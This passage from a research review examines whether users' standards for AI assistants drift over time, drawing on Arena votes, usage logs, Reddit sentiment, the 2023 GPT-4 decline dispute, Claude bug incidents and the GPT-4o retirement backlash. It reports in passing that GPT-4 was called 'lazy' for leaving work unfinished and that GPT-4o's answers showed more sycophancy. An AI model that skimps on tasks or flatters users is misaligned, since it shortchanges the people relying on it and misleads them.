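The timing of the rise also affects how far the estimate can be extrapolated. Chen and colleagues convert it into an annual rate of about 21 points. But in their month-by-month estimates, the level in August 2024 was 17.8 points above May 2023, a rise of 1.2 points a month, or about 14 a year. The main estimate is higher because it gives most weight to the busy months of 2024, when the rise was steeper. The August level probably also includes some of the unexplained jump in the last week.

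Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and they may follow new releases more closely than most people. The standards of someone who uses one assistant for recipes and emails might have changed much less. The study gives no estimate for such users.

### Arena since August 2024

Across all models on Arena, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The share stayed about the same because harsher voting roughly cancelled the effect of better models. If we picked one model at random from the battles of August 2024 and another from those of May 2023, the later one's expected score would be about 78%.

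The share of "both are bad" votes has since fallen. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that it was 18.8% for English conversations in June–August 2024 and 11.4% in April–July 2025. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, gives a longer series for battles between the top 25 models. The share was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first such model, and to about 9% in the latest period.

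Standards could have kept rising despite these figures. Only four models appear in both of Caoui's samples, so nearly all the answers came from different systems. On the normal curve, a fall from 18.8% to 11.4% means the better answer in a typical comparison moved 0.32 standard deviations further above the threshold. That could happen if quality rose by 0.32 and the threshold stayed still, or if quality rose by 0.82 and the threshold rose by 0.5. Gostev cautions that users' prompts and expectations have changed.

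The site changed as well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) describes a new interface, launched on 27 May 2025, which lets people ask follow-up questions after they vote. The next two models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes came from these follow-ups. Hard prompts and coding questions had also become more common. The 2025 release identifies sessions but not returning users, so researchers cannot use it to repeat the comparison of the same voters over time.

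This dataset and the 2024 data that Caoui used both include the full conversations. A researcher could ask people to judge saved answers from 2024 again, which would hold both the question and the answer fixed. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have replicated the frozen-pair study on newer votes.

### Did better models make people harsher?

Chen and colleagues think the pattern fits a reference point that rises as people get used to better AI, but their data cannot establish this. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period (its correlation with time was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily, such as media criticism of AI or the use of chatbots for serious work, would fit the votes equally well. The log also doesn't record which models people used elsewhere.

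Arena assigned one kind of exposure, because the platform chose which models a voter met in each battle. Voters were not harsher in the battle after meeting a strong model, as they should have been if strong models immediately raised voters' standards. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, rejections in the next battle changed by −0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09. When the researchers compared voters only with themselves, the change was −0.25, which means slightly milder votes.

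This is evidence against an immediate contrast, but it doesn't tell us much about slow adaptation. Over the whole period, each 100-point rise in the average strength of Arena's models was associated with a 7.3-point rise in rejections. At that rate, if a single battle made up one hundredth of a voter's relevant experience, it would add only about 0.07 points, too little for the test to detect. The changes around major releases are also inconclusive. The share of rejections on frozen pairs rose by 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but it had fallen by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April.

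The votes cannot separate a higher threshold from closer scrutiny either, since both can leave choices between answers unchanged.

Few tests have asked people to judge identical items again, and those tests differ from Arena in important ways. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate a human-written research idea mixed in with AI-generated ones, then rate the same idea again a median of 23 days later. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% range −0.12 to 1.01), so the scientists became slightly milder if anything, though the change was not statistically significant. At the pace of the Arena trend, the average would fall by only about a tenth of a point in three weeks, which a study of this size could easily miss.

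Research on synthetic speech comes closer to testing the effect of exposure. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) reused recordings from an earlier listening test that covered 187 sources, most of them speech synthesizers. They played only the recordings from the better sources to new listeners, and scores tended to fall. In the group that heard only the top eleven sources, the score of the lowest-ranked one fell by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi also cite an earlier test in which the scores of three older systems fell by a full point when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones, though the three stayed in the same order.

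They attribute the drop to listeners' tendency to use the whole scale, whatever they hear. Someone who hears only good voices will still rate the worst of them as bad. The effect arises within one listening session and may disappear afterwards, whereas Arena's newcomers were already harsher on their first recorded vote. Still, the speech tests show that an unchanged recording can score lower when it is judged alongside better ones.

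Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the same idea for AI models over a longer time. Researchers would give some people a stronger model and others a weaker one for matched tasks. Everyone would then judge the same saved pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair and saying whether each one was acceptable. If the people who had used the stronger model rejected more answers, exposure to it would be the cause, because nothing else would differ systematically between the groups. Researchers would include answers with known flaws to test whether those people also scrutinized answers more closely, and would repeat the ratings after a delay to see whether the effect lasts.

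## What do usage records and complaints across releases show?

Unlike Arena's voters, who visit the site to compare models, most people use an assistant to get something done. Their conversations and the complaints they post elsewhere are evidence of how satisfied they are. Both sources cover far more people than any experiment, but they mostly concern models that were not kept fixed.

### Good and bad exchanges in ChatGPT

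OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimated satisfaction without surveying users. It labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message in the same conversation, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. A reply such as "thanks, that worked" suggests a good exchange, and "no, I asked for the French version" suggests a bad one. Good exchanges became more common over time. By mid-2025 they outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's summary, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

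If users' standards were rising, they were probably rising no faster than ChatGPT was improving. We can't tell from the ratio whether standards rose at all, because OpenAI released several better models over the period. A user who demanded more in 2025 and got more would look as content as before.

The ratio of good to bad exchanges also depends on what people use ChatGPT for. It was highest for self-expression, at about seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help. A shift from technical help to self-expression would raise the ratio even if users' expectations stayed the same.

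The method also misses people who leave the conversation. They may send no further message because they gave up after a useless answer or because they got exactly what they wanted.

### New users or changed users?

A trend across all users can occur because individuals change their behavior or because different people start using the product. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated these causes using records from Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, for April to September 2024. One sample covered users as a whole, with about 1,000 conversations from each day. The other followed 11,905 people who had not appeared in the previous three months and so were probably new. It deliberately included many frequent users, who would be rare in a random sample.

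Chatbot use changed considerably overall, mostly because new users used the chatbot differently from the start. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Between the first and last quarter of a person's active days, their messages became 6–10% more complex and the share of tasks the chatbot completed rose by 0–2%, about a third of the corresponding changes across all users.

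Task completion is a poor substitute for satisfaction. Hicke and Tomlinson used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to label whether the chatbot had done what the user wanted. Even people find this hard to judge, and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample. When the researchers checked conversations from another chatbot, many labelled "incomplete" contained no real task, such as those where the user had only typed "Hi". They therefore treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's request was.

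The study can't show whether anyone's standards changed, but a fall in a company's thumbs-up ratings could similarly come mostly from new users. On Arena, returning voters seemed to have become harsher too.

People's questions may change more over several years. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Topics became more varied and more sensitive. Health topics were 33% more common in conversations with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5, and mental health topics were 19% more common. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions grew from about 11% to almost 50%, so ChatGPT influenced some of what they discussed next.

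These figures pool all 300 people, who did not all start at the same time, so they may also include some of the newcomer effect. But if a person does move from asking about recipes to asking about chest pain, their ratings may become harsher because they hold medical advice to a stricter standard, even if their standard for recipes hasn't changed. In a record of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without topics, this would look like standard drift.

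### After the first weeks

Studies that follow the same people through their first weeks with an assistant avoid the problem of newcomers joining the sample. Their results differ, partly because "satisfaction" can mean several things.

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. On a five-point scale, perceived usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62. Trust, ease of use and intention to keep using Copilot hardly changed. Employees reported using it less for charts and presentations than they had planned, while their use for writing messages and summarizing stayed closer to their plans.

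In the first survey, employees predicted whether Copilot would improve their work, and in the second they reported their experience of it. The fall in usefulness therefore measures the gap between their predictions and their experience, which is disconfirmation in Oliver's sense. It doesn't show whether they would have judged the same answer more harshly in week eight than in week one.

The researchers also sorted employees into three groups by their answers to the first survey. Of the 19 most enthusiastic, 68% had moved to a less enthusiastic group by the end, while 40% of the 35 sceptics had moved up. Some of this movement would have happened anyway through regression to the mean, because people with an unusually high or low score one week tend to score closer to average the next time. The rest looks like novelty wearing off among the enthusiasts and prejudice wearing off among the sceptics.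 The trial had no comparison group without Copilot, so it is unclear how much of the movement regression to the mean explains.

Trust can also fall and then recover. In *It Became My Buddy, But I’m Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026), twelve professional evaluators looked for usability problems in videos over five sessions, with help from two AI assistants, one set up to behave like a novice and the other like an expert. Trust and perceived efficiency started high, fell in the second session and recovered from the third onwards. The evaluators first noticed the difference in the assistants' expertise in the second session. The fall in trust is therefore consistent with sharper scrutiny, but twelve people are too few to establish the link.

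Satisfaction went up for emotional conversations. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 kept using AI as usual. Satisfaction rose by 17.9% in the first group and 6.6% in the second, a difference of 11.3 percentage points (95% range 0.2 to 22.3).

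The active group started out less satisfied than the other group, at 3.41 out of 5 against 3.73, so it had more room to rise. After adjusting for each person's starting satisfaction, Chandra and colleagues still found that the active group scored 0.58 points higher. But about a quarter of participants dropped out, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

Low expectations may explain part of the rise. Of the 59 active users who came to see more empathy in the chatbot and said its emotional intelligence had met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or none. One of them said they would now expect a basic level of it, including the ability to comfort someone who is sad. That person might be less pleased by a later chatbot with the same abilities, but the study ended too early to test this.

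### Sentiment on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI. An AI model found 363,546 posts that named a company or one of its models. For posts about a single model, an automated classifier then labelled the writer's attitude to it as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that three people had also labelled, the classifier scored 0.82 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers then compared posts from equal periods before and after each release.

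The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, mostly replacing neutral ones. Posts about Google's models also became more negative. For Anthropic's models, by contrast, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%.

If people who use AI had simply become harder to please, posts about every company should have become more negative. A shared rise in standards could still be part of the story, provided that other causes outweighed it at Anthropic. Suppose it added ten percentage points to each company's negative share. Other causes would then have to add another 9 points at OpenAI and take away 32 at Anthropic. Whatever number we choose for the shared part, something else has to explain a gap of 41 points between the two companies. (The periods differ by a year,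 so the figure is rough.)

The releases suggest some of those other causes. The most favourable shift followed Claude 4, when negative posts fell by 10.5 points and positive ones rose by 5.3. Anthropic also opened Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to the public when it released the model. In samples of 100 posts, 13 mentioned the tool before the release and 64 did afterwards. The model, the product and the subject of discussion therefore changed at once, and the people posting may have changed too.

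Some of the unfavourable shifts had little to do with the quality of answers.

- GPT-4o, in May 2024, brought the largest rise in any theme that the researchers tracked. Posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, largely because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that users could not yet try.
- DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had the worst shift of all, with negative posts up by 16 points. Posts about DeepSeek had multiplied about nineteenfold, and many came from new users who met errors and outages.
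- GPT-5 raised the negative share for OpenAI by 10.3 points, amid protests over the removal of GPT-4o. The next version, GPT-5.1, partly reversed the shift.

The quieter period before GPT-4o looks more like people tiring of a model. For about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, negative posts about OpenAI rose steadily and positive ones fell. But OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times in those months, and there were two waves of complaints that it had got worse.

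### People who don't post

All these percentages describe posts, and most users never write one. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that people in these communities are probably more technical than the average user and took up AI earlier.

The share of negative posts also depends on which users post. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1,000 are not. If 1 in 100 satisfied users posts praise and 1 in 10 dissatisfied users posts a complaint, there will be 90 positive posts and 100 negative ones, so 53% are negative. A year later, ChatGPT is no longer new, and only 1 in 200 satisfied users posts praise. There are now 45 positive posts and still 100 negative ones, so 69% are negative. In this example, habituation has changed how often people post about the assistant, but not how satisfied they are or what standards they hold it to.

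App reviews have the same weakness, but they show what people compare a new version with. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to the version in use at the time. Common phrases in the negative reviews included "bring back old C.AI" and "worse every update". The average rating rose or fell by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, with no consistent trend. If each update had been worse than the last, the ratings should have kept falling, unless disappointed users left and more easily pleased ones replaced them. The study can't rule that out because it did not follow individual users.

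### GPT-4 in the spring and summer of 2023

Users who say an assistant has got worse are sometimes right. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains that attempts to improve a model can have unintended effects.

By July 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had declined, but OpenAI denied making it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions. One test asked the model to think step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%. In another test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written dropped from 52% to 10%.

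Many people took the results as proof of their suspicions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the paper they criticised had tested only prime numbers. When they added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that neither model was really checking. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "not prime".

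The revised paper, which produced the figures above, used both kinds of number. Its results show how much the choice of questions mattered:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Other numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both together | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Measured accuracy collapses between releases if the test contains only primes, but improves greatly if it contains none. The March model does better on non-primes here than in the critics' test, probably because the critics left out numbers with small factors, which are easier to recognize as non-prime.

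The programming test had a similar problem. The June model often put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers counted such answers as failures. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user cited a re-analysis that removed the marks. With the marks removed, the June model solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March model solved 26. But the prompt had asked for code only, so the June model had become better at programming and worse at following that instruction.

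A change in a model's behaviour can disrupt software that feeds its answers straight into another program. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that such a change can also stop prompts that people have worked out by trial and error from working. Users could therefore be right that GPT-4 had become worse for their purposes, even if it was as capable as before.

Sceptics at the time offered another explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. The programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and users were seeing more of the flaws. Closer scrutiny could also explain the rising rejections of frozen models on Arena. Nobody tested this explanation on the people who were complaining, for example by asking them to rate saved answers from March again. Both explanations may be true, since the model's behaviour certainly changed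 and users had months of practice.

### Faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 users began to report that Claude was giving worse answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers shared examples of broken code, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly limiting the model to save money. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. It acknowledged two faults in a public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025). The first affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the second affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August.

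Anthropic eventually found three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, at its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The other two interfered with how the system chose each next piece of text, which sometimes put odd characters into answers. Because each bug had different symptoms and affected different models, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's own checks had missed the problem, and users' reports helped the company find it.

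The faults may also have affected the Reddit data. Claude 4.1, which came out on 5 August 2025, was the only Claude release after which attitudes worsened, with negative posts up by 6.4 points. Many of these posts may have described bugs, but the figure alone doesn't separate them from posts by people who disliked the new model or had expected too much of it.

Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in its programming tool:

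- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, because long waits had made the tool appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
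- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had not changed the models themselves, and programmers who used them directly, without the tool, were unaffected. A researcher who checked only the model's version would have concluded that nothing had changed and might have blamed the users. Anthropic nearly made this mistake, because the reports were at first hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Willison (2026), who had been sceptical of the complaints about GPT-4 three years earlier, wrote that the new complaints were "grounded in real problems".

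Some people who complained had probably received ordinary answers but judged them more severely because they had read that Claude was getting worse. The first bug of 2025 initially affected a small percentage of requests, and the deletion bug of 2026 affected only sessions that had been left idle. To count the mistaken complaints, Anthropic would have to match each complaint to the request behind it, and its account of the 2026 faults includes no such comparison.

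### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In the last weeks of 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, writing part of a program and leaving comments telling the user to fill in the rest, or describing how to do a task instead of doing it. On 7 December, OpenAI replied from the official ChatGPT account on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended to make it lazier. It said that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. In a later post, it said that the model had not changed by itself, but that a difference between versions might affect only some prompts, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice it.

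In January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo and said it was meant to reduce cases of laziness. The company evidently accepted that the model sometimes left work unfinished. But the flaw may have been there all along, so the release doesn't prove that it first appeared in November 2023.

OpenAI never published a cause, as Anthropic later did for Claude, and three explanations remain possible. The November update may have made the model lazier, and users took a few weeks to notice. OpenAI may have changed something around the model, such as its standing instructions, which a statement about model updates would not necessarily cover. Or the model may have been about as lazy as before, while users asked for longer programs, became less patient with gaps, or saw other people's complaints and started looking for examples.

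Running the same prompts on the versions from before and after 11 November could have tested the first explanation. Asking users in December to rate answers saved in October would have tested whether they had become less patient. Without either check, the episode is equally weak evidence for and against a drift in users' standards.

| Episode | Complaint | Later findings | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
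| GPT-4, spring and summer 2023 | Worse answers in general | Behaviour differed between the March and June versions; the tests did not show a loss of capability | Whether users had also begun to notice more flaws |
| GPT-4, late 2023 | Unfinished work, or "laziness" | OpenAI reported no model update after 11 November and later released a version meant to reduce the problem | The cause, and whether the model or its users had changed |
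| Claude, August–September 2025 | Worse answers and broken code | Three bugs in the systems that run the models | How many complaints came from people the bugs had affected |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive | Three changes to the tool, with the models themselves unchanged | How far news of the problem made people judge normal answers more harshly |

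## Why did many users prefer GPT-4o to its successor?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many ChatGPT users protested that the company restored the old model within days. This is the best-documented case of people judging a new model by the one before it. The two models differed in style, but raters who did not know which was which split almost evenly between them. The protests therefore seem to reflect what some users had lost more than a widespread judgment that GPT-5 gave worse answers. Nobody appears to have tested whether long use of GPT-4o had changed those users' taste.

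### Replacement, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and GPT-4o began to disappear from the consumer apps. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), Willison called its removal the biggest single complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum.

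The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he admitted that the "autoswitcher", which chose the version of GPT-5 that answered each question, had broken for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some early complaints may have been about this fault. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a later post in which Altman said that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some features of GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

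On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it had since made newer models friendlier and more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

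The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch an emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. And 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people if ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users.

### Four explanations

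Several explanations fit the protests, and more than one can be true of the same person.

- Real differences: GPT-5 may have been worse for some purposes, such as comforting someone. If so, people who had never used GPT-4o should also prefer its answers for those purposes, without knowing which model wrote them.
- Acquired taste: long use may have taught people to like GPT-4o's style. Regular users should then prefer its answers in a blind comparison more often than newcomers do.
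- Loss aversion: people tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. Users should then object to losing GPT-4o's strengths even if GPT-5 makes up for them elsewhere.
- Broken workflows: people had built prompts and routines around GPT-4o. Their complaints should concern particular tasks and fade once they have adapted.

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For someone used to GPT-4o, that model is the natural reference point.

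Suppose a new model scores two points higher than the old one for correctness and two points lower for warmth, and users care equally about both. A newcomer finds the models equally good, because 2 − 2 = 0. A user of the old model who counts losses twice as heavily as gains gets 2 − (2 × 2) = −2 and prefers the old model. Correctness would have to rise by four points to make up for the lost warmth. If the same person had started with the new model, the lost correctness would count double when they switched to the old one, and they would prefer the new model. Loss aversion therefore favours whichever model the user had first, whereas a taste for warmth favours the warmer model in either order.

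### The protesters' reasons

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and other practical tasks (instrumental dependency), about 27% described an emotional bond with the model (relational attachment), and 6% described both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

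These percentages are low partly because almost 60% of the posts fit none of Lai's ten categories. Of the roughly 500 posts that expressed dependence or attachment, 80% expressed attachment.

The practical complaints suggest that the switch disrupted workflows, since some users had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* likewise reports that some users' loss was mainly professional. But Lai also found users who thought GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable on complex work, which suggests that the answers differed too.

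Some of the anger was about OpenAI removing the choice between models. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Someone could object to a forced switch on principle without strongly preferring either model.

Wu's later study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and identified 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal. Each post could count towards two reasons.

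| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, so small differences between the rows mean little. The number of posts peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, six months after the first removal. Objections had not faded by then, at least among people who posted, which suggests that broken workflows were not the whole problem.

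Both studies describe committed protesters. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider sample of 137,154 posts on any subject from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, so attachment was a large part of the reaction but perhaps not most of it.

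The reaction also varied with language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample was small and nearly all from X, so the gap could also reflect which communities were most active on those two days. GPT-4o may also have written differently in Japanese.

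### The Replika update of 2023

Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had reacted similarly two years earlier. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back began replying "let's change the subject".

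*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from about 25% of all posts to 38%. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many of the sad posts the researchers read described the companion as lost. In March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

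Replika had removed something people were paying for, so their anger doesn't show that changing versions is upsetting in itself. In two experiments, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether it is by asking users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Imagined update | Average mourning |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 people)** | |
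| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 |
| Companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment (302 people)** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion can talk to and love many more users at once | 40 |

People expected to mourn slightly more if an update improved their companion's understanding of language than if nothing had changed. A sense of losing the original companion can explain that result, but real differences in quality can't. The option to go back reduced expected mourning when the companion had turned cold but increased it when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. However, people were reacting to imagined updates and may misjudge how they would feel about a real one.

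### Blind comparisons

People can protest losing a product they would not choose in a blind test. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with one that had won blind taste tests, and protests made it bring back the old recipe within three months. If the GPT-4o protests were mainly about losing a familiar companion, users who compared GPT-4o with its successor without knowing which was which should have shown no strong preference for GPT-4o.

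Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 soon after GPT-5's release. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on subjects such as life advice, venting and casual chat. Each prompt went to the chat versions of both models, and the evaluators did not know which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties.

This evidence is too weak to support Surge AI's claim that evaluators clearly preferred GPT-4o. If evaluators had been equally likely to choose either model, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eight. The conversations also covered only personal subjects, where GPT-4o's admirers thought it strongest.

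The evaluators did find GPT-4o more casual and less robotic, though they marked more than half of both models' answers as robotic to some degree. They reported problems with sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. Some felt that GPT-4o understood their feelings, while others found its warmth excessive. A nearly even split can therefore include many people with strong preferences in opposite directions, and a small minority of ChatGPT's users is enough people for a protest movement.

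An anonymous developer also built a public website where people could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while people who used AI for emotional support or creative work often still preferred GPT-4o. The overall split is unreliable because it includes only people who chose to post.

In the blind test, the developer told both models to write short answers without formatting so that people couldn't easily tell them apart, but this also removed much of the style that people said they missed. A researcher could instead keep the style and ask people to guess which model wrote each answer. If regular users still preferred GPT-4o's answers when they thought the other model had written them, GPT-4o's name could not be the reason.

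Which version of GPT-5 people used also matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by which answers users choose during ordinary chats. After adjusting for style, the chat version of GPT-5 tied for first place, while the version that reasons before answering came 19th at its default setting. The ranking did not include GPT-4o, but people whose questions went to the reasoning version may have had good reason to be disappointed, which a test of the chat version would miss.

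### The empathy measurement

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, on the reasoning model o4-mini and on GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Another AI model scored all 2,100 replies.

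GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, with no statistically significant difference overall. In the mental health conversations, the newer models scored slightly but significantly higher. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), but also more likely to give advice best left to a professional.

If the conversations count as independent, the scores rule out a fall of more than about 0.13 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The study is therefore precise enough to detect a large loss of empathy as its AI judge measures it. There are several reasons to doubt that this measure captures what users missed:

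- The protesters had mostly not moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. The paying users who won GPT-4o's return had access to the full GPT-5 and its successors.
- All three models received an instruction to "be warm", which could hide differences in how warm they are by default.
- The median score was 9 for every model, which left little room at the top to separate a good reply from one that a user would remember.
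- Keeman and Keeman did not compare the scores with human ratings. The scoring system is a product of a company that one of them founded, and nobody independent has validated it against experts.

An AI judge's ratings can also fail to reflect disagreements between people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 20 pairs of texts from GPT-4o and GPT-5 on six measures. One person preferred GPT-4o on four measures and another preferred GPT-5 on all six, but an AI judge chose GPT-5 at least 90% of the time on every measure. In a comparison of two DeepSeek models, the judge strongly favoured the model that most people liked less.

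Keeman and Keeman suggest that users noticed a change in how the models handled risk and called it a loss of empathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so its best replies stood out in users' memories. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and no users took part in the study. The study can't show that people imagined the change, especially since Surge AI's evaluators noticed differences in tone without knowing the models' names.

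### Did users acquire a taste for GPT-4o?

Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise steadily soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. This fits the idea that people came to like GPT-4o's style by using it. But ChatGPT also gained a memory feature and a more natural voice that year, and people who already wanted a warm companion may have started using it as one.

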